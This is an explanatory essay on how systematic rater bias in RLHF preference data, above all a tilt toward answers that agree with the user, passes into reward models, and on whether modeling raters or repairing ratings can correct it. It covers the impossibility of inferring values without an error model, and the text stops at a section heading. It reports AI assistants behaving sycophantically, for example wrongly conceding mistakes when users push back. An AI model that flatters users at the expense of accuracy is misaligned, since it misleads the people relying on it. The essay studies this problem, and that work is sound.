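# Fixing rater error in AI training: modeling the rater or repairing the ratings

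## How ratings become a reward, and which errors survive

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it where they can recognize good behavior but cannot write a formula for it, which covers most of what a chatbot does. The people who judge the outputs, called raters, make mistakes. Random mistakes average out over many ratings, but systematic ones do not. If raters tend to favor answers that agree with the user, a system trained on their ratings will learn to agree with users even when they are wrong.

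Researchers have tried to correct such biases either by modeling how raters go wrong or by getting better ratings. What each approach must achieve depends on how a rating becomes a reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing against it. The version now standard goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. With a chatbot, the rater instead reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Each choice is recorded as a comparison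 between two outputs.

Comparisons are too expensive to collect for everything a system does in training. The contractors in the 2017 experiments saw less than 1% of the system's activity. So the second step is to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each output, until its scores predict the comparisons that people did make. In the third step, the developers adjust the AI system so that its outputs score highly, usually with a penalty for changing its behavior too much. No person looks at most of the outputs in this step, and the system is trained toward whatever the reward model has learned from the raters, including their mistakes.

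Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still gives as the basis of the most common training objective. For two outputs A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it reads:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

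Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points determines the odds that one beats the other. The rationality parameter, β, sets how closely choices follow rewards. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark built on simulated raters, describes a rater who chooses at random when β = 0 and always picks the output with the higher reward as β grows toward infinity. The usual training objective leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. By itself this does little harm, because the predicted choices depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, so halving one and doubling the other leaves them unchanged.

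Fitting the reward model means running the formula backwards. If a share p of raters choose A over B, the gap that best explains their choices is

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula assumes that all raters judge on one hidden scale, and that only the distance between two outputs on that scale affects the choice. It also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the distance grows and favor no particular kind of answer, so a rater is as likely to err toward a flattering answer as toward a blunt one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a single fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as uniform noise, and so cannot represent a bias.

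Real raters violate the other assumptions too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, and differences between people. Casper and colleagues collected rates of agreement among raters and between raters and researchers from three well-known RLHF projects, and these ranged from 63% to 77%. Standard practice treats the disagreement as noise. Christiano and colleagues already allowed for error in their 2017 system by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right choice is.

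### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose a user asks a question that rests on a mistake, and raters compare two answers, one correct and one that goes along with the mistake. Every rater prefers the correct answer, but 30% of the labels flip at random because of haste or misclicks. Then 70% of the comparisons favor the correct answer, and with β = 1 the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. This random error makes the gap much smaller than it would be without the flips, and it can still make a small sample favor the wrong answer. With 11 ratings, the wrong answer gets a majority about 8% of the time. With 101 ratings, it does so less than once in 10,000 tries.

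Suppose no labels flip, but 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer because it agrees with the user. This error is systematic, so the gap stays at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favor of the wrong answer however much data anyone collects. A larger sample mostly increases confidence in the wrong answer, which a panel of 11 picks about 75% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels, and reward learning still improved along the same curve as with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory suggests that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend shows clearly. But the noise came from the Bradley-Terry model, so it was the kind of error the method assumes, and the result doesn't show that learning would hold up with raters who consistently favor certain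 kinds of answers.

A shared bias can also matter when it affects only a minority of ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a hypothetical case in which stressful working conditions affect a fifth of all ratings, making raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one style of answer in those ratings. The overall preference on an evenly matched pair moves from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap moves by 0.12. The paper does not show that this happens to real raters, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias, as does its warning about correlated raters. If raters work in groups of 200 and the judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure.

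Optimization then enlarges the gap. In the idealized version of the third step, the trained system's odds of giving one answer over another equal its original odds multiplied by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. With the gap of 0.41 from the example, the odds of the wrong answer rise by half if λ = 1 and about 58-fold if λ = 0.1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this process in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where β means the strength of optimization, 1/λ, and not how rational the rater is. They prove that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when the raters' log-odds do, averaged over pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one. The reward can therefore favor correcting answers on average even when agreeing answers win most pairs, because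 a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

### Do real ratings lean?

The most studied bias is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Early evidence that ratings contribute to it comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first tested five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all five were sycophantic in ordinary text tasks. When a user questioned its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers then examined the feedback.

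"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzes 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs, and a Bayesian logistic regression predicted the rater's choice from those features. The regression got 71.3% of held-out comparisons right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features capture most of what a reward model could learn there. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points, other things being equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness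 also raised an answer's chance of being preferred.

Under the formula, the six-point increase from 50% to 56% is a reward gap of 0.24, twice the gap in the stressed-rater example. Optimization can turn a gap of that size into a large change in behavior, even though six points sounds small. A more serious doubt is that the feature "beliefs, biases, and preferences" covers both a user who is wrong about vaccines and a user who asked for a short answer and got one.

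Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, went back to the question with a grader that first checks whether the user's claim deserves agreement. They measured how much more often the winning answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie. Much of the margin came from cases where the user was right. The results for users who were wrong depend heavily on the dataset:

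| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters do not reward flattery consistently. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims, while raters for Community Alignment slightly penalized it. *ELEPHANT* (2025) also found mixed results in 1,404 requests for personal advice. Winning answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even clean data may teach a reward model to favor agreement in general, if the dataset is full of users who are correct and agreement with them is rewarded for good reasons.

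Ratings are only one source of sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy grew, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage began. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms they measured decreased. Later tests found that public reward models tilted toward agreement on only roughly 30–40% of prompts that state a false belief.

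### Raters who cannot tell and raters who would rather please

A rater comparing answers may favor a wrong one either because they can't tell which is right or because they can tell but pick the pleasing answer anyway.

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues isolates the errors raters make because they cannot tell which response is correct. The researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to subtle errors about probability. For each prompt, they generated one response that corrected the mistake and explained why, and another that defended it persuasively. Five raters judged each pair without looking anything up, as instructed. They had not written the prompts, so they had no stated belief of their own to protect. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the responses weren't flattering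 the raters' own views, the most likely explanation for their errors is that the persuasive defenses fooled them.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar problem. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the defense of the mistake above the explained correction 45% of the time. It also scored the defense above a bare denial 95% of the time, but that figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the denials were single sentences such as "That seems wrong to me" while the defenses were polished paragraphs.

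More time does not necessarily help a rater who cannot recognize the errors. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit. They consider carelessness a tractable problem but the inability to judge hard tasks a fundamental limit of RLHF.

A rater who would rather please is harder to detect in an experiment. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may choose the answer that feels more supportive or saves the user's face, without sharing the user's belief. They distinguish this from a rater who shares the misconception and votes for it sincerely, which is a case of being unable to tell that the answer is wrong. They conjecture that if sincere self-agreement matters much, sycophancy should be worst where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this. The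 hh-rlhf regression can't distinguish the two kinds of rater either, because both produce the same pattern in the data.

### Two kinds of fix

*Rater modeling* keeps the original ratings but reinterprets or reweights them using an error model, which describes how a person's choices depart from what the person values. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred the wrong answer, which put its reward 0.41 ahead. If agreement with the user adds 1.0 to an answer's apparent reward under the error model, subtracting it puts the correct answer ahead by 0.59. But the votes can't show whether that 1.0 is bias, because they also fit an unbiased rater who values agreement that much. For this reason, some theorists hold that nobody can infer values from behavior without first assuming an error model.

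*Signal repair* keeps the usual formula and reduces the errors in the signal by changing the data, the help that raters get, or the way votes are combined. Suppose the same raters see a source that settles the question, and the share choosing the wrong answer falls from 60% to 20%. The ordinary fit now gives a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favor of the correct answer, without a model of the rater. This works to the extent that the raters erred because they could not tell which answer was right. Evidence helps much less when a rater knew the right answer but chose the wrong one out of kindness.

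Some methods mix rater modeling with data cleaning. Horter and colleagues, for instance, lower β for comparisons that an AI judge considers likely to reflect a cognitive bias. This is rater modeling, because β describes how rational the rater was at that moment. It also comes close to cleaning the data, since a comparison with β near zero has almost no influence on the reward model.

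## The argument that values cannot be inferred without an error model

To subtract a bias from a set of ratings, we must first decide which part of the raters' behavior is the bias. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, explained early on why we can't decide this by collecting more data. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, considers a plan in which an AI system watches what a user says and does, infers what the user wants, and tries to bring it about. The inference step is known as inverse reinforcement learning, which means working backwards from behavior to the reward behind it.

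Christiano sets aside every practical obstacle to this plan by supposing that computing power is unlimited and that a lookup table lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem, since real systems have limited data and computing power, but considers even this version wide open. The table contains the person's mistakes along with their sensible choices, without marking which are which.

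Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this does not remove the need for an error model. A perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person's behavior, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system needs to know which actions not to copy, and only an error model can provide that information. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" and doubts that writing one is any easier than writing a complete model of human behavior. Ordinary training can't produce one either, because it rewards a model equally for predicting the good and bad parts of a decision.

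In RLHF, unlike in this plan, raters judge outputs instead of demonstrating what to do, so a trained system can write better answers than its raters could, provided they recognize the better answer. But their judgments raise Christiano's problem again. Given every comparison a rater would ever make, a reward model could predict every choice, but it would also score flattering answers exactly as the rater does.

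The essay reached a wider audience in November 2018, shortly after the launch of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, reported that the site would carry daily posts from three new series. One series, *Value Learning*, opens with six posts on "ambitious value learning", the attempt to use human behavior to infer a utility function that an AI could safely maximize. Christiano's essay is the second post and introduces the problem. In the third, Stuart Armstrong argues that a system could not learn both biases and values without further assumptions. Later posts discuss what happens when the error model is wrong. The series then considers whether an AI needs a utility function at all.

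### The proof

Armstrong's post rests on a paper. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. The reward, R, scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns the reward into behavior, and contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. The behavior itself is a policy, π, which gives the person's action in every situation. Together:

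p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. The paper assumes that the observer knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add no information. Any pair (p, R) that produces π fits the evidence, and the observer has to choose among these pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward (Theorem 1). The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the behavior π whatever the reward is. This planner is compatible with every reward, so the behavior rules none of them out. They see this as a case of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

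Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, adding a constant to every reward changes no choices, so it does no harm. Another disappears if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains no matter how many environments the observer sees, because the person's rationality is unknown.

So far the result is unsurprising, since it allows any planner at all, however absurd. The usual remedy in such cases is Occam's razor: among the explanations that fit, prefer the simplest. Most of the paper is about why that fails here. It starts with three pairs that fit any behavior perfectly and explain nothing, which the paper calls degenerate:

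| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero for every action |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

In the first pair, the person wants nothing. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. In the third, the person is perfectly irrational and does exactly what they most want to avoid.

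Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates an object. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward gives π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three degenerate pairs is π with a few lines of code added, so its complexity is within a small constant of the minimum. A rule that favors simple explanations will therefore rank all three at or near the top.

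A fourth construction starts from the pair (p, R) that people would consider reasonable. It defines a negated planner −p that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, which means the negated pair (−p, −R) fits the behavior exactly as well as the reasonable pair but has the opposite values. The negated pair is only two minus signs more complex, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's values from their reverse.

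The paper also argues that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which would mean that Occam's razor counts against it. One example of this complexity is anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes a person's judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full error model has to include how large that effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, and the conclusion about negated values doesn't depend on it.

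The proof has a technical weakness because program length depends on the programming language. In a language contrived to give the reasonable pair a one-character name, that pair would be the simplest. The theorems therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like negation are short, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. An appendix extends the result to measures that also count a program's running time. Rohin Shah, who introduced the posts in the series, finds the proof suggestive but cautions that it does not clearly carry over to the methods machine learning uses to favor simple models.

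The last result concerns the cost of guessing wrong. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one available, measured by a particular reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues the theorem that, for any policy a that an AI system might follow,

max over R of Regret(a, R) ≥ ½ × max over a′ and R of Regret(a′, R)

In words, under some reward the system's policy has at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the best policy scores 10 points more than the worst under a reward R, and no reward gives a wider gap. If the system's policy scores 7 points more than the worst, it falls 3 points short of the best, so its regret under R is 3. Under −R the ranking flips and its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

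This is a worst-case bound, and a system with good prior beliefs about which rewards are likely could do far better on average. But those beliefs would have to come from somewhere other than the behavior. Staying uncertain doesn't avoid the problem either, because if a system gave R and −R equal weight, the expected reward of every action would be zero, leaving it no basis for choosing between them.

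### Three readings of one rater

In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred a wrong answer that agreed with the user, so the log-odds of choosing it were 0.41. At least three planner-reward pairs produce that number. In the table, the "reward gap" is how much more the rater values the flattering answer than the correct one, and "pull" is a bias toward agreement that is unrelated to the rater's values.

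| Reading | Reward gap | How the rater chooses | Log-odds of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values truth but is swayed | −0.59 | β = 1, pull of 1.0 | −0.59 + 1.0 = 0.41 |
| Values flattery and chooses well | +0.41 | β = 1, no pull | 0.41 |
| Values falsehood and chooses badly | +0.59 | β = −1, pull of 1.0 | −0.59 + 1.0 = 0.41 |

The bottom row is the negated pair from the proof. A rationality parameter of −1 describes a rater who systematically chooses against what they value. A developer who accepted the top row would train the system to give correct answers, one who accepted the middle row would train it to flatter, and one who accepted the bottom row would train it to prefer false answers even when they please nobody.

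Different comparisons would narrow this down somewhat. If raters still tend to choose the correct answer when both answers flatter the user equally, they can't care only about flattery. But no set of comparisons can distinguish the rater in the top row from an unbiased one who values agreement at 1.0 alongside accuracy. Comparisons can show how much agreement affects the choice, but not whether the effect belongs in the planner or the reward.

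### Alice and the deadline

Armstrong and Mindermann's result can seem remote from practice because it allows planners of any kind, however strange. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later post in the series, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans show how an ordinary error model can fail on an ordinary person. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for an immediate reward of −1, or waits, for a reward of 0. Working also earns her a later reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn R. Alice waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth. An observer has to infer R, which is how much she cares about the task.

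The "optimal" model assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise of unknown size. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only shrinks the payoff. Each day she waits therefore raises the model's probability that the task is worth less to her than the work it takes, and after six days that probability is close to 1. Then she does the task. The full sequence fits the model only if her choices were very noisy all along, so its estimate of R jumps back to about where it began, and nine days of observations have added almost no information about what she wants.

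The second model allows that Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives extra weight to immediate consequences. In a common version, a consequence d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full weight. With k = 1, doing the work tomorrow feels half as bad as doing it today, so putting it off for a day always looks attractive until no days are left. This "possibly discounting" model estimates the reward, the noise and the degree of discounting together, and it never assigns a high probability to the conclusion that Alice doesn't care.

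The second model does better because Steinhardt and Evans thought to include procrastination, which they treated as a mistake. In a third model, Alice could enjoy the pressure of a deadline, and that model would also fit the same nine days.

Even so, Alice is an easier case than Christiano's, because the optimal model made a prediction that turned out false. Steinhardt and Evans's other character, a long-term smoker called Bob, would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior accurately across a wide range of imagined circumstances, but most people would not want an AI assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would fail to find a person's true values even with data from an infinite series of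 such scenarios.

Even where models' predictions differ, the difference may be too small to matter in training. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boredom is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong can easily score lower, and training for accuracy would then select the model with the wrong values. The same problem can occur with ratings. In the hh-rlhf data, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a reward model can be wrong about one of them and lose little accuracy.

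### Assumptions that people already share

People infer one another's goals all the time, and fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. An observer can't learn these assumptions from behavior alone, but can learn a great deal from behavior by starting with them. They conclude that researchers should look for the smallest set of assumptions that works. Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) gives some candidates, including the assumptions that regret is a sign of a mistake and that what people say they want should mostly agree with what they do.

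A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer a person's values. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seems to rule out the theories that they want nothing or want the opposite of what they do. Armstrong replied that each such observation eliminates some candidate rewards but leaves a vast number of others, many of them simpler than the right one. Adding enough examples to single out the right one would amount to writing it by hand. Armstrong later pursued a research agenda to state the missing assumptions and described the work as long and complicated.

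The commenter has a point, though, because developers don't need to know a person's complete values to correct a rating. In the flattery example, they need only assume that a rater who prefers a factually wrong answer has made a mistake. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, and it eliminates two of the three readings in the table. It also lets developers measure the size of the bias by comparing the ratings with reference labels, which are answers they treat as correct and obtained independently of the ratings.

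Without such labels, developers who agree that flattery is a bias know only the direction of the correction, not its size. If the true pull of flattery is 1.0 but they estimate it at 0.3, the wrong answer stays ahead by 0.11. Later work derives bounds on how accurate an error model has to be.

People also agree less about what counts as a mistake on questions that are not factual. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. They also cite 1974 work on the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles where many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A rater who prefers a comforting answer about a bereavement to a blunt one may be biased, or may be right about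 what a good answer is. The Chatbot Arena voters who rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims are a harder case, because calling those votes mistakes means relying on someone else's moral judgment.

Evidence beyond behavior can supply some of the missing information. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes a poker player who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. An observer who could read her decision procedure could tell them apart, because in the first case she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are good, while in the second she estimates them from his manner and calls if they are bad. A rater's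 written reasons might help in a similar way. The observer would still have to assume that the parts of the procedure mean what they appear to mean, or that the rater's stated reasons are the real ones.

Large language models have made shared assumptions much easier to obtain, because they learn from large amounts of text in which people call things mistakes, excuses or bad advice. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* contends that GPT-4 was already good at identifying what people value. If that is right, developers can ask a model whether a rating looks biased and get an answer most people would accept, without writing the assumptions down. The theorem still holds, because the model only predicts what people would call a mistake, and the developers have to assume that people are right. The models also learn any blind spots common among the people who wrote the text.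 *Training human models is an unsolved problem* raises the worry that any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict people without representing their values at all.

### Rough models for narrow tasks

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and their mistakes are more or less random. These models fail in tasks like designing a city, running a company or setting policy, because the consequences are too far-reaching.

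When raters check short arithmetic answers, treating their errors as random is probably close enough. That assumption is less safe for questions about marriages, investments and politics, which a general-purpose chatbot also gets, and one reward model has to cover them all. Optimization can also amplify the error that a rough correction leaves. With a weak drift penalty (λ = 0.1), even the leftover gap of 0.11 would triple the odds of the wrong answer.

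One possible remedy, by the same arithmetic, is to optimize less. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions quantilizers, systems that choose at random among the top few percent of actions instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer gives up some performance but is less affected by small errors in its reward. However, developers who give up performance may lose customers to those who don't.

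### Changing the target

One reply is to define the goal as what a person would conclude after getting good information, help, and time to think, rather than try to find a hidden reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe the premise behind this approach, which is that people tend to decide more in line with their values when they put more resources into a decision, by thinking longer, consulting experts or trying out the options. They name Christiano among those who have made proposals of this kind.

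This approach avoids Theorem 1, which concerns splitting behavior into a planner and a reward, because it never makes that split. Its target is the choices raters would make under good conditions. Those choices are a kind of behavior, so better prediction is again the right aim. Developers can also observe some of them by recording what raters choose after seeing good evidence. AI-written critiques are a practical way to provide such evidence.

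Choosing the conditions under which raters judge still requires a normative assumption. Someone has to decide which sources the raters see, who helps them, how long they deliberate, and why their later judgment should count for more than their first. These choices are easy to defend for factual questions, because a person with the relevant evidence is more likely to be right, but for contested questions the result may depend on the steps taken to reach it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and cite this as a reason not to rely on a person's assessment of their own rationality.

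Help can also become manipulation, and a capable AI helper could argue a rater into almost anything. Another of the paper's appendices tries to define the difference: an AI overrides a person's reward when it puts them in a situation where their own behavior serves that reward badly. An observer must already know the reward to apply this test, but the main attraction of changing the target was that no one would have to know it. Developers who rely on assisted judgment therefore need an independent check that the help makes raters more accurate and not merely easier to persuade. Reference labels provide one when a question has a known answer, but otherwise developers have to trust the process. Steinhardt and Evans considered it an open challenge to turn such proposals into workable and safe algorithms.

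## Learning human biases from data, and how accurate the model must be

Developers who want to correct ratings with an error model could learn the biases from data instead of listing the ones they know of, since such a list would be incomplete and partly wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In one of their examples, a graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes the student is rational apart from noise can't infer whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later.

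### Learning the planner

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a planner turns a reward into behavior. Shah and colleagues use a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. Gradient descent can adjust the network until it reproduces a person's behavior from known rewards. It can also adjust the rewards while the network stays fixed. The impossibility theorem applies when both are adjusted at once from a random start. In the experiments, acting on the rewards inferred this way earned 2.6% of the maximum, about what a random guess would earn.

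The researchers assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The negated planner and reward still fit under that assumption, so they add one of two others:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the person's planning from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The researchers then freeze it and infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts to the person's behavior while the rewards adjust too.

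Shah and colleagues simulated the people, so they knew the true rewards. Each simulated person moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The simulations covered five biases, two of which were forms of hyperbolic discounting. The naive discounter set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated discounter foresaw this temptation and took a longer, riskier route around it. The myopic person planned only a few steps ahead, and the overconfident and underconfident people misjudged how often their moves would go astray. An unbiased person brought the number to six, and adding a noisy version of each made 12.

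The scores below give the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner earns when it pursues the inferred reward.

| Method | Average of all 12 | Naive discounter | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behavior | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Network that learns the bias, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
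| Network that learns the bias from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal behavior | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

For the naive discounter, learning the bias from known rewards raised the score from 86.4% to 91.1%. Replacing the network with an exact calculation instead raised it to 96.1%, even though that calculation wrongly assumed there was no bias. The network's approximation therefore lowered the score by about twice as much as learning the bias raised it.

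The network imitates value iteration, an algorithm that calculates how good each square is by repeatedly passing values back from neighboring squares. It made only ten passes, which Rohin Shah said was probably too few to express optimal planning when Daniel Filan interviewed him about the paper in 2020. Learning the bias also could not improve the score much, because the score depended mostly on finding the best square. If a person eventually reaches that square, a method can locate it even with a wrong model of how the person chose the route.

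The exact planner did much worse with noisy people, scoring 8.7% for one who was unbiased but noisy. On average, the network that learned from known rewards scored almost 18 points higher than the exact planner. The paper's conclusion that approximation losses far outweigh the benefit of learning a bias therefore holds for people who act without noise. An exact planner that allows for noise would be a fairer comparison in the noisy cases, and Shah expected it to do better than the network version.

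Better networks would reduce the approximation loss, but the method would still depend on its assumptions. With ratings, developers would use reference labels in place of known rewards and apply the bias measured on settled questions to open ones. This works only if raters make the same errors on both. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people may use different rules of thumb in different domains. A rater who resists flattery when checking arithmetic may still be swayed by it when judging a business plan. Raters may also change with practice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume fixed behavior.

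If developers don't know the rewards, they may have to intervene to find out whether a bias exists. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail, and an observer who sees only the picks. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to work 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 70% of the time, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching for longer.

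Confirmation bias can be easier to expose, because it grows with the user's confidence. If the observer makes a favored option fail many times in a row, a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. The proof assumes the user is already quite confident, and the test can fail for a bias that does not depend on the user's beliefs.

### When a known bias helps

A bias does not have to hide what a person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that biased behavior can reveal more about the reward than optimal behavior does, if the observer knows the bias. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s for someone who plans perfectly:

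V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

P is the chance that action a leads to situation s′, r is the immediate reward and γ discounts future rewards. Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice produces random error, distorting P produces optimism or an illusion of control, and lowering γ produces short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues simulated eight such biases at various strengths in small random environments. Every bias except a form of loss aversion made the reward easier to infer at some strength.

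Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver merges between two other cars, and the observer must work out which of four rewards the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead does much the same thing under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing. One who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if speed matters enough, and this behavior gives the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward.

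Noise can help for the same reason. A rater who always picks the better of two answers reveals only which is better, while one who errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with a known β, also reveals how much better it is.

In these results, the observer uses the same equation that produced the behavior, with the right kind of bias at the right strength. When Chan and colleagues instead treated the biased people as noisily rational, the results could be worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes the person is noisily rational would conclude that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

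Partial knowledge of the bias still helped. Models that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often did better than models that assumed noisy rationality, and so did models that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But Chan and colleagues note that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model. Developers who know that raters favor agreement, but not how strongly, can expect to reduce the damage from that bias but not to learn more than they would from rational raters.

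The experiments used simulated people because checking the method on real people would require knowing what they value, which is what the method is supposed to infer.

### How wrong the error model can be

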